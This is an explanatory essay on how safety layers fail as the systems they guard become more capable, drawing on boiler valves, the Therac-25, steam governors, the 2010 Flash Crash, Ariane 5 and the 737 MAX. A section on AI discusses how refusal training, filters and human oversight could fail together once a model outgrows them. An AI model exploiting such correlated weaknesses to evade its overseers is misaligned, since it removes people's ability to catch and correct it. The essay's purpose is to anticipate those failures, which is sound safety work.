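# When simple safety layers stop working as system capability grows

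## What a safety layer is and when it counts as having stopped working

A safety layer is a mechanism, separate from the part of a system that does the work, that designers add to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a boiler's relief valve, a fuse, a spam filter and a rule that a second person must sign large payments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s 2022 glossary counts passive systems, safety systems that start automatically or by hand, and administrative controls as safety layers, and groups them under hardware, software and management control.

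A safety layer can fail for ordinary reasons, such as rust, a design mistake or somebody disconnecting it. It can also fail while in perfect working order, because the system it guards has become more capable. Capability here means everything a system can do, including its speed, its range of actions and the authority people have given it. Engineers have seen this kind of failure in steam plants, chemical reactors and computer networks. It now matters for artificial intelligence, where developers place safety layers around systems whose abilities keep growing.

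### The margin of a boiler valve

If the steam outlet of a boiler closes while the fire still burns, pressure climbs until the relief valve opens. The boiler code that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes requires valves that can discharge all the steam the boiler can generate, with the pressure rising no more than 6% above the maximum allowable working pressure. The rule compares two quantities. Call the amount the layer can handle H, and the amount that a system of capability c demands of it D(c). The margin is the difference:

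M(c) = H − D(c)

The threshold is the level of capability at which M reaches zero. Suppose a valve can discharge 12,000 pounds of steam an hour, and the boiler's owner fits larger burners in stages.

| Steam the boiler can generate (lb/h) | Margin (lb/h) | If the outlet closes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | The valve limits the pressure |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | The valve limits the pressure |
| 12,000 | 0 | The valve only just limits the pressure |
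| 13,000 | −1,000 | Pressure keeps rising |

Demand rises by the same step each time, but the accident count is the same in the first three rows. The danger comes from the excess, max(0, D(c) − H), which stays at zero up to the threshold. A record without accidents therefore doesn't show whether the margin is wide or nearly gone. Anticipating the threshold requires measuring H and D separately.

Boiler inspectors use a written threshold. The National Board's *2025 NBIC, Part 3, S10.1* (2025), a flow chart from an American inspection code, classifies work on a boiler as an alteration if it raises the steaming capacity above the minimum relieving capacity on the nameplate or in the manufacturer's records. The owner can check a planned change against that number.

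Valve makers also rate their valves below the capacity they measure. One method in the boiler code sets the rated capacity at 90% of the average in the maker's tests, so a valve rated at 12,000 pounds an hour would typically pass about 13,300. This margin protects people, but an owner who exceeds the rating by 5% will probably get away with it and may conclude that the limit was never real.

The valve is a convenient example because H and D share a unit. A human reviewer or a text filter has no equivalent of pounds of steam per hour, so in those cases the formula is only a guide to which two things to compare. The formula also treats H as fixed, but H changes too if the layer decays or if the system can act on the layer itself.

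### Gradual, abrupt and silent failure

Margins can run out in different ways, and they typically shrink gradually where demands vary in difficulty. For example, a filter may stop every crude attempt to get past it but miss a few ingenious ones. As the attempts improve, the share that gets through slowly rises. The harm grows roughly in step with the shortfall, which gives people some chance to notice and respond.

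An abrupt failure gives little or no warning. Nuclear engineers speak of a cliff edge effect, which the IAEA defines as severely abnormal conditions that follow when a small deviation in some parameter sets off an abrupt transition. A chemical reactor can fail this way because, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains, the heat from a reaction can grow exponentially with temperature, while the cooling capacity grows only linearly. The reactor is stable as long as cooling exceeds heating. Once heating exceeds cooling, even slightly, the mixture warms, which speeds up the reaction, produces more heat and widens the gap further.

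A safety layer fails silently when it appears to work but does not. The closest term in the IAEA's glossary is "latent weakness", an undetected degradation in part of a safety layer. Growth can cause silent failure even when nothing has degraded. An Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) summary of a runaway reaction at Grimsby in January 1992 lists two critical factors: an earlier 10% increase in batch size had slightly raised the temperature at the end of the reaction, and on the day the reactor went beyond the range that the instruments could measure. The staff therefore lost their early warning. Silent failure is the worst case for anyone trying to foresee a breakdown, because the evidence of trouble disappears along with the protection.

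### A test for true cases

Many accidents involve both a powerful system and a failed safety layer. To count as a case of a layer that capability outgrew, an accident should meet four conditions:

1. The layer once worked, against real demands, at a lower level of capability.
2. Nobody changed the layer, and it did not decay.
3. The system grew in capability.
4. The failure traces to that growth: with the earlier, weaker system behind the same layer, the harm would not have happened.

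The first condition excludes layers that never worked and only seemed to by luck. The second excludes layers that people neglected or removed. The fourth is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen, and real accidents seldom have a single cause.

The January 2006 explosion at the Synthron chemical plant in Morganton, North Carolina, shows that it can be hard to say what counts as a safety layer and when it has stopped working. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) found that the plant had received an order 12% larger than its standard batch and that the superintendent had scaled up the recipe to make it in one go. Almost all the extra raw material went into the first charge, and the plant was also short of one solvent. As a result, the vessel started with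 45% more reactive monomer than in the standard recipe, and the peak heat output was at least 2.3 times as high, which was more than the condenser could remove.

Synthron is best described as a mixed case. Growth clearly contributed. The people in charge were thinking of a 12% change while the demand on the condenser more than doubled, so the measure of growth they used was a poor guide to D. They did not know H either, because nobody had documented the condenser's cooling capacity. A previous manager had enlarged batches by trial and error until the condenser nearly flooded. But the second condition fails because scale, rust and sediment from 30 years of service had probably cut the condenser's capacity by at least a quarter. The CSB judged that a clean condenser combined with automatic emergency cooling would likely have prevented the runaway. It did not say that a clean condenser alone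 would have done so, which suggests that growth accounts for a good part of the failure.

### Why the Therac-25 fails the test

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, looks at first like a better example. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it as a smaller, more versatile successor to the Therac-20 and gave its software much more responsibility. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines massively overdosed six people.

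The hazard came from using one machine, the Therac-25, for both X-ray and electron therapy. X-rays needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron therapy did, and a metal filter on a rotating turntable absorbed much of the energy. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the beam without the filter. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. One software routine had already taken its beam settings from the first entry, while another moved the turntable to match the correction. The software apparently had no check that the beam settings matched the turntable position.

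The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. She was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The failure was silent in the sense above because the display showed an underdose when the patient had received an overdose.

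The older Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced the pattern to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and then to the bug that had caused the Tyler accidents. On the Therac-20 the bug was a nuisance but hurt nobody, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on.

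Those circuits are the safety layer, and AECL did not carry them over. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, a later account, that the company decided "not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks" and relied on software checks for many of their functions. (An interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds, such as the turntable being in position.) AECL left the interlocks out of a new machine rather than stripping them from a working one, but the effect is the same for the test. The layer had once worked and the software had gained authority, so the first and third conditions are arguably met. The second is clearly not met. The two machines come close to a controlled comparison for the fourth, because the same bug injured patients where the interlocks were missing and blew fuses where they were present.

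The opposite verdict has some force if the software checks are treated as the layer and the operator as part of the system. The layer then coped with slow operators and failed with fast ones. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, the operator's typing had become faster with practice, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until the hospital's physicist explained how quickly to type. But the argument requires a software check that worked only when the operator typed slowly, and there seems to have been no check for this particular mismatch. The students in Chicago also triggered the bug as beginners.

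The distinction matters because the remedies differ. After the recall, AECL added the hardware safeguards that the design had left out. When growth has exhausted a margin, there is nothing to restore, because the old layer is still in place but is no longer enough. Leveson and Turner add two cautions that apply to both kinds of failure. They argue that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself, which is why code that had been harmless in one machine could kill in another. They also object to accounts that blame only a software error, since most accidents in complex technology combine technical, managerial and organisational causes. The fourth condition should therefore require that growth was a necessary cause, but not that it was the only one.

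### AI systems and their safety layers

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is usually a language model with tools that let it, for example, run code, search the web or send messages. It works towards a goal over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. A model that becomes an agent gains capability even if its knowledge stays the same, because it can do more with less supervision.

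Developers use several kinds of safety layers on AI systems. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives typical examples: training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking after release. Using several layers together, so that one can catch what another misses, is called defence in depth. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting this strategy across training, deployment and later monitoring.

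If a defence in depth has three layers, each missing one dangerous event in ten, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same event only once in a thousand. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, all three miss one event in ten. For this reason the IAEA treats the independent effectiveness of the levels as a necessary element of defence in depth. Independence is easy to lose. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Growth in capability could have a similar effect in AI, since a model good enough to get past its refusal training may get past a filter and a human reader for the same reason. Evidence of effectiveness in real conditions remains limited, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so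 it is uncertain how well the layers work together outside the laboratory.

Much of the protection depends on oversight, meaning the testing, monitoring and investigation of an AI system to detect and correct bad behaviour. Some oversight relies on the reasoning text, or chain of thought, that a model writes before it answers. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "oversight" more narrowly, for governance and after-the-fact review, and use "control" for measures that act before or during operation. They also recognise an "active" form of oversight, in which a person watches in real time. They argue that this works only if the overseer understands the system and can step in before the damage occurs. They give a car's fuel injection as an example of a system that runs too fast for this.

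Both requirements can be read as margins. A reviewer has limited understanding and time, and reviewing a more capable system may take more of both while the reviewer stays the same. Boiler owners can read the relevant number from a nameplate, but overseers of AI have no agreed rating for a reviewer, a filter or a monitoring team, and they may not know how quickly the demand is rising. The question is what predicts that a safety layer will break down as a system grows, and whether anyone can locate the threshold for AI oversight before a system crosses it.

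## Systems that move faster than their safety loop can respond

Many safety layers need enough speed as well as enough capacity, because they work by feedback. They measure what a system is doing, compare it with what the system should be doing, and act on the difference. Measuring and acting take time, and the system keeps moving in the meantime.

Suppose a machine runs 10 revolutions a minute too fast, and once a second a controller subtracts exactly the error it measures. The error falls to 0 and stays there if the reading is current, but if the reading is one second old, the error repeatedly cycles through 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, because each correction matches the error from a second earlier. With the same delay, subtracting only half the measured error lets the system settle, while subtracting more than the measured error makes the swings grow. Smaller corrections keep the system stable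 under longer delays, but they leave errors in place for longer.

In *Governors and Stability Theory*, a set of lectures on the history of control engineering, Åström says that feedback can stabilise unstable systems and make good systems out of bad components, but warns that it can also cause instability. A feedback layer that is too slow can make an otherwise steady system oscillate, whereas an undersized relief valve only provides too little protection.

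### The steam governor

James Watt's firm began fitting centrifugal governors to its steam engines at the end of the 1780s. A centrifugal governor has two heavy balls that hang from hinged arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Ball and Holmes, in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos*, give the example of a mill that connects one more loom. The extra load slows the engine, so the governor lets in the steam needed to carry it. The governor mainly kept the engine's speed even, but it was partly a safety layer because it also held back an engine that suddenly lost its load.

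According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton had seen a device similar to the governor controlling millstones at the Albion Mill in London. The firm tried to keep its governor secret, but the first copy appeared in 1793 and the design spread throughout England over the next ten years. By 1868 England alone had about 75,000 governors.

Bissell describes three weaknesses that appeared as the governor spread. It could not fully restore the speed after a change in load, it responded slowly, and friction in the mechanism could make it "hunt", as engineers called it when the speed kept swinging above and below the right value. Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, write that engineers at the time were puzzled because the governor held some engines at a constant speed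 but made others swing strongly enough to risk breaking the machine. Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2020) report in *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* that accidents were quite common.

Sotomayor, Mello and Braga's *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System* reports that design improvements towards the middle of the 19th century made governed engines less reliable. Bissell dates hunting, the oscillation of engine speed around its set point, to early in that century, so the improvements probably aggravated an existing fault.

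### What Maxwell and Vyshnegradskii found

James Clerk Maxwell studied governors in 1868 because of an electrical experiment in which a coil had to turn at constant speed. He showed that a disturbance to a governed machine is a sum of components, each of which can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing more and more widely, or swing less and less. With a good governor, every component dies away. To test for this, Maxwell wrote down the equations for small disturbances, found the roots of the resulting polynomial, and checked that every root had a negative real part. He complained that inventors considered only the way a machine is "designed to act" and overlooked the oscillations.

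Ivan Vyshnegradskii, an engineer in St Petersburg who later became Russia's finance minister, reached the same conditions independently in 1876. *Иван Алексеевич Вышнеградский* (1948), a biographical essay from a collection edited by Vavilov, explains what was new in his approach. Earlier theorists had usually analysed the governor as if its spindle turned at a fixed speed. This leaves out the feedback, because the governor changes the speed of the engine that turns it. Vyshnegradskii analysed engine and governor as one system. In the notation of Sotomayor and colleagues, the engine holds its speed if:

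bIη/m > 1

- b is the friction in the governor that grows with the speed of movement, as in oil. It takes energy out of the balls' swing, and with too little of it they overshoot.
- I is the moment of inertia of the flywheel, the heavy wheel on the engine's shaft. A heavier flywheel gains and loses speed more slowly, which gives the governor time to act.
- η is the change in the engine's steady speed for a given change in load. A small η looks like good quality, because the engine barely slows under load. But the governor must then move the valve a long way in response to a tiny change in speed.
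- m is the mass of each ball. Heavier balls are harder to start and stop, and the same friction damps them less.

The condition can also be written as Iη > m/b. The left side is roughly the time the engine's speed would take to recover if the governor reacted instantly, and the right side is roughly the time the balls' motion takes to die down. The engine has to be slower than the governor, and the margin can be measured in seconds.

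An imaginary engine has an Iη of 6 seconds and an m/b of 2 seconds, so its stability number bIη/m is 3. Its maker then improves it in four steps.

| Change | Stability number with this change alone | Iη so far (s) | m/b so far (s) | Stability number so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Halve the friction b | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Cut the flywheel inertia I by a fifth | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
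| Cut η by a fifth | 2.4 | 3.84 | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| Raise the ball mass m by half | 2.0 | 3.84 | 6.0 | 0.64 |

Each change is safe by itself, so an engineer who tested them separately on the original engine would have approved all four. Together they bring the number down to 0.64, and the engine hunts. In this order, the cut in η takes the number below the threshold. If the maker had left the friction until last, the number would have been 1.28 before the final step, and the smoother bearings would have seemed to be the cause.

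Vyshnegradskii's design rules, as Åström lists them, confirm that heavier balls, less friction, a lighter flywheel and a smaller η all reduce stability. The clearest evidence that makers moved in these directions is for η. Bissell describes attempts to build "isochronous" governors, which hold the same speed at every load and so push η towards zero, and reports that these governors often had stability problems. For the other terms, the usual explanation, from Lev Pontryagin's textbook on differential equations, is that more powerful engines needed heavier valves and therefore heavier balls, better machining reduced friction, and faster engines had lighter flywheels. This is plausible, but it is a reconstruction guided by the formula, not by measurements of successive engines. Later in the century, spring-loaded designs made governors much smaller, which would have helped stability.

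Hunting only partly meets the test for a safety layer that capability outgrew, because friction and ball mass belong to the governor, so makers who changed them were altering the safety layer as well as the engine. The equations that Ball and Holmes use also imply a cleaner case, in which the load rises while the engine and governor stay the same. The stability number η equals the steady speed divided by twice the load, and the steady speed falls as the load rises, so η is inversely proportional to the load raised to the power 1.5. In this idealised model, an engine with an η of 3 reaches the threshold and starts to hunt when its load grows to about 2.1 times its original value.

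### What happens past the governor's threshold

Ball and Holmes calculated that when friction falls below the critical value, the engine begins to swing around its steady speed. The swings widen as friction falls further, which would give an operator some warning. Sotomayor and colleagues show that this gradual growth depends on the shape of the curve relating the balls' position to the engine's torque. For some shapes, the small swings are themselves unstable, so the engine can jump to much larger ones.

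Vyshnegradskii left dry friction, the kind between rubbing surfaces, out of his solution, which led him to claim that every governor needed an oil-filled damper. Later researchers corrected that claim, but his stability condition still held. Kuznetsov and colleagues recount how Andronov and Maier proved that an engine meeting this condition will settle after a disturbance of any size, even with dry friction.

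An engine that doesn't meet the condition can still appear to run normally. In simulations with dry friction, Furtat and Kuznetsov found a region beyond the threshold where small disturbances die out but large ones are no longer guaranteed to. An engine in that region could run smoothly for months until a big change in load made it oscillate. Tests with small disturbances would not reveal the problem.

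Governors had been in use for about 80 years before Maxwell published his analysis. Åström cites the historian Stuart Bennett, who found that knowledge of the stability conditions stayed for many years within a circle of scientists around Maxwell and did not reach ordinary engineers. Vyshnegradskii had more influence because he wrote for designers. The stability threshold could have been calculated much earlier if someone had analyzed the governor and the machine it controlled as one system.

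### How much information a loop needs

In the 20th century, control theorists found limits that apply to every possible design. One of them concerns information. Nair and Evans (2004), in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates*, and Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control Under Communication Constraints*, asked how much a controller must learn about an unstable system in order to keep it in check. They describe the system by its modes, the separate patterns in which a disturbance can develop. A mode with the value λ multiplies a disturbance by λ at every step, so it is unstable if |λ| is greater than 1. According to their result, the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise the system over a channel carrying R bits per step only if:

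R > Σ log₂|λ|, summed over the unstable modes

Suppose a system has one mode that doubles each step, and the controller knows the state to within 1 unit. After one step, the uncertainty has grown to 2 units. One bit of information can identify which half of that range contains the state, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 unit. One bit per step therefore only keeps the uncertainty constant, and the controller needs more to reduce it. Controlling a mode that grows eightfold each step takes more than 3 bits per step, and controlling a system with both modes takes more than 4.

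This is a margin in the same strict sense as the boiler valve's, since supply and demand are both in bits per step. A channel of 2 bits can cope with a mode that grows 3.9-fold at each step but not with one that grows fourfold, and cleverer software at either end makes no difference. (The theorem resembles the law of requisite variety, the principle that a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it faces.)

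The bound is a minimum for linear systems whose behaviour the controller already knows, and the system may still swing widely even when the channel exceeds it. Real sensors typically send far more than a few bits, so delay and noise usually cause problems before the data rate does.

### Stein's argument about bandwidth

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, dealt with those practical limits in a 1989 lecture that appeared in print in 2003 as *Respect the Unstable*. He started from a result by Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs. At each frequency ω, a feedback loop multiplies disturbances by some factor S. The loop helps where S is below 1 and does harm where S is above 1. For the loops Stein considers, Bode's result is:

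∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π Σ p

The integral runs over all frequencies, and p is the growth rate of each unstable mode. If the system is stable without the loop, the right-hand side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires equal amplification at others. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. If the system is unstable without the loop, the right-hand side is positive, so total amplification must exceed total suppression.

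Real motors, sensors and computers work only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, Ω. All the amplification has to fit below that limit, although in theory a designer could spread it thinly over an endless range of frequencies. With a single unstable mode that grows at rate p, the worst amplification must be at least e^(πp/Ω), even if the loop suppresses nothing.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its flight computers. Its instability grew at about 6 radians per second, and the available bandwidth was about 40, so the smallest possible peak was about 1.6. That limits the phase margin, a standard measure of how much extra lag a loop can tolerate, to about 36 degrees, below the 45 normally required for military aircraft. With the same hardware, the minimum peak would be 2.6 for an airframe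 twice as unstable and 6.6 for one four times as unstable. The data-rate theorem gives the point where control becomes impossible, while Stein's formula shows that control gets worse at an accelerating rate well before any such point.

He also stresses that the controller of an unstable system is critical to its operation. A driver can take over if a car's cruise control fails, but no pilot could have reacted quickly enough to replace the X-29's computers if they had failed. Because control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, even a well-designed control loop can recover an unstable aircraft only from disturbances up to a certain size.

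### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets have safety layers called circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how these breakers performed that day.

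Prices were already falling that day amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 pm, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

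Three kinds of breaker existed at the time:

- The market-wide breakers responded to falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index. At its lowest point, at about 2:47 pm, the Dow was 9.2% below the previous day's close, so they did not trip. A fall of 10% would not have stopped trading either, because the rules provided for no halt at that level after 2:30 pm.
- The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single share, but only on its own market. Trading elsewhere continued.
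- The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, had an automatic pause for moments when a cascade of orders threatened to push the price too far. It tripped at 2:45:28 and stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The pause came too late for many individual shares. Some trading firms had already withdrawn, so orders traded at whatever prices remained, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had recovered by about 3 pm.

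The market-wide breakers were therefore slow. They triggered only after a very large fall in a broad index, and their halts could last an hour or more, which suited people reading news and telephoning clients. In June 2010, exchanges began testing a five-minute pause for any large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In April 2013 they began replacing this pause with price bands and also tightened the market-wide rules. The bands started as a pilot, which the SEC made permanent in 2019.

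| | May 2010 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide triggers | Falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 |
| Starting point for measuring the fall | A level set once a quarter | The previous day's close |
| Halt at the first trigger | One hour, or 30 minutes from 2 pm; none from 2:30 pm | 15 minutes; none from 3:25 pm |
| Individual shares | No common rule across exchanges | Price bands that follow the recent average; a five-minute pause if trading stays stuck at a band for 15 seconds |

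The new market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The price bands had a harder test on 24 August 2015, when SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. This faster safety layer also created a feedback problem. Some traders complained that the pauses made funds harder to price, because the shares inside them had stopped trading.

The Flash Crash meets the four conditions only in part, so it is not a clear case of computers becoming too fast for a rule built for people. The market-wide breakers had halted trading once before, in October 1997, but regulators loosened the triggers in 1998, so the breakers in place in 2010 were not the version that had worked. The role of speed is also in dispute. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices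 fell, which suggests that they were not reacting to the crash in some new way. A huge sale made without regard to price might have hurt a slower market too. Speed is probably a better explanation of why nobody could step in than of the crash itself, since the worst fall in the E-Mini took seconds.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to understand the market, but it worked because it stopped trading long enough for buyers to return before the selling resumed. Any safety layer that is slower than its system, including a person who has to approve an AI agent's actions, can use the same approach as long as the system can stop safely, which an X-29 cannot do in flight.

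## Systems that leave the range their safety layer was designed for

A safety layer can be fast enough and still fail because the system has entered conditions that its designers never considered. A layer's operating range is the set of conditions it was designed and tested for, which can include temperature, speed, load and the kinds of fault the designers had in mind. People have measured or calculated how much the layer can handle only within that range, so any figure for its capacity or safety margin outside it is a guess.

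Designing for an operating range means assuming that the system will stay inside it. Designers often don't write this assumption down because it seems obvious to them. For example, a team that builds a rocket knows its flight path, and sees little reason to record that a component suits only that path. This becomes a problem when other people reuse the component or make the system more powerful, because they can't check an assumption they don't know about.

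### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to software carried over from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that works out the rocket's orientation and motion. One routine aligned the unit before lift-off. It did nothing useful in flight, but it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. On earlier Ariane models, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted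 to change software that worked well.

The routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program then converted that number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. This caused no trouble on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and after about 37 seconds the number was too large for the 16-bit format. The routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

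The programmers knew that such conversions could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these three values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Nothing in the source code explained why three variables had no protection, so outside reviewers had little chance of questioning that belief.

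The rocket carried a second, identical inertial unit as a backup. Under the specification, a unit that detected any error had to report it and shut down, and the main computer would then switch to the other one. This is a sensible safety layer against random hardware faults, which seldom occur in two units at once. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so one mistake disabled both. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

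Ariane 5 comes close to meeting the four conditions for a safety layer that capability outgrew. Nobody had altered the backup arrangement, the new rocket was more capable, and the old flight path would not have caused the overflow. The first condition is doubtful, because no overflow occurred on Ariane 4 and so the backup arrangement never had to handle one.

A ground test with signals simulating Ariane 5's predicted flight would have exposed the fault. Engineers had planned to use the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. Lions accepted their technical reasons but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. He also argued that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. Such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

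### The Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody rechecked the Ariane 5 assumption after the system changed. Boeing did recheck an assumption when it expanded a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, but the check left out most of the conditions pilots would later face.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

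The main account of how MCAS grew is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds when both the angle of attack and the g-force were unusually high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

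The pilots were the safety layer if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. In a July 2015 document, Boeing put their typical reaction time at about 4 seconds and warned that a reaction slower than 10 seconds would be "catastrophic". The warning came from a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing repeated these figures in later versions of the document, including the March 2016 version that gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

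The larger limit made a slow reaction more dangerous. On the two flights that later crashed, the first automatic movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds. If a 10-second movement uses the full 2.5 degrees at a steady rate, a pilot who reacts after 4 seconds has 1 degree to undo, while one who takes 10 seconds has 2.5. Under the old limit, neither would have had more than 0.6 degrees to undo from a single activation. Still, the old limit did not guarantee safety, because a given movement has more effect at high speed and the simulator warning came before the redesign.

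The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had justified its reliance on pilots. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". It kept that rating after pilots tried the 2016 redesign in a simulator.

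Those simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not a fault that might cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Airline pilots would therefore have to deal with several problems at once, some of them misleading, while the test pilots only had to recognise the stabiliser movement.

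On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They switched off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the stabiliser, and continued safely by hand. The safety margin was evidently so thin that the outcome depended on the crew.

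### Did MCAS outgrow its safety layer?

The four conditions give a mixed verdict:

1. **The layer once worked.** This is only partly true. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, so they had some history behind them. But the weaker version of MCAS never carried passengers.
2. **Nobody changed the layer.** This is doubtful. On the day that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. Pilots kept their skills but lost information that could have helped them.
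3. **The system grew in capability.** MCAS clearly did, both in the distance it could move the stabiliser and in the speeds at which it could act.
4. **The failure traces to that growth.** This is probably true, although a broken sensor started both accidents.

The sensor fault doesn't rule out the fourth condition, since a safety layer is supposed to cope with faults. The original design also required a high g-force before MCAS could act, so a false angle reading alone should not have triggered it in an ordinary climb after take-off. The version Boeing delivered had no such requirement. The growth of MCAS was therefore probably a necessary cause, as was its reliance on a single sensor.

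Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on the KC-46 tanker that was much easier for the crew to handle than the one on the 737 MAX. It used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

Several Boeing employees came close to identifying the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either accident. The same month, an engineer wrote that a pilot trying to counteract MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue.

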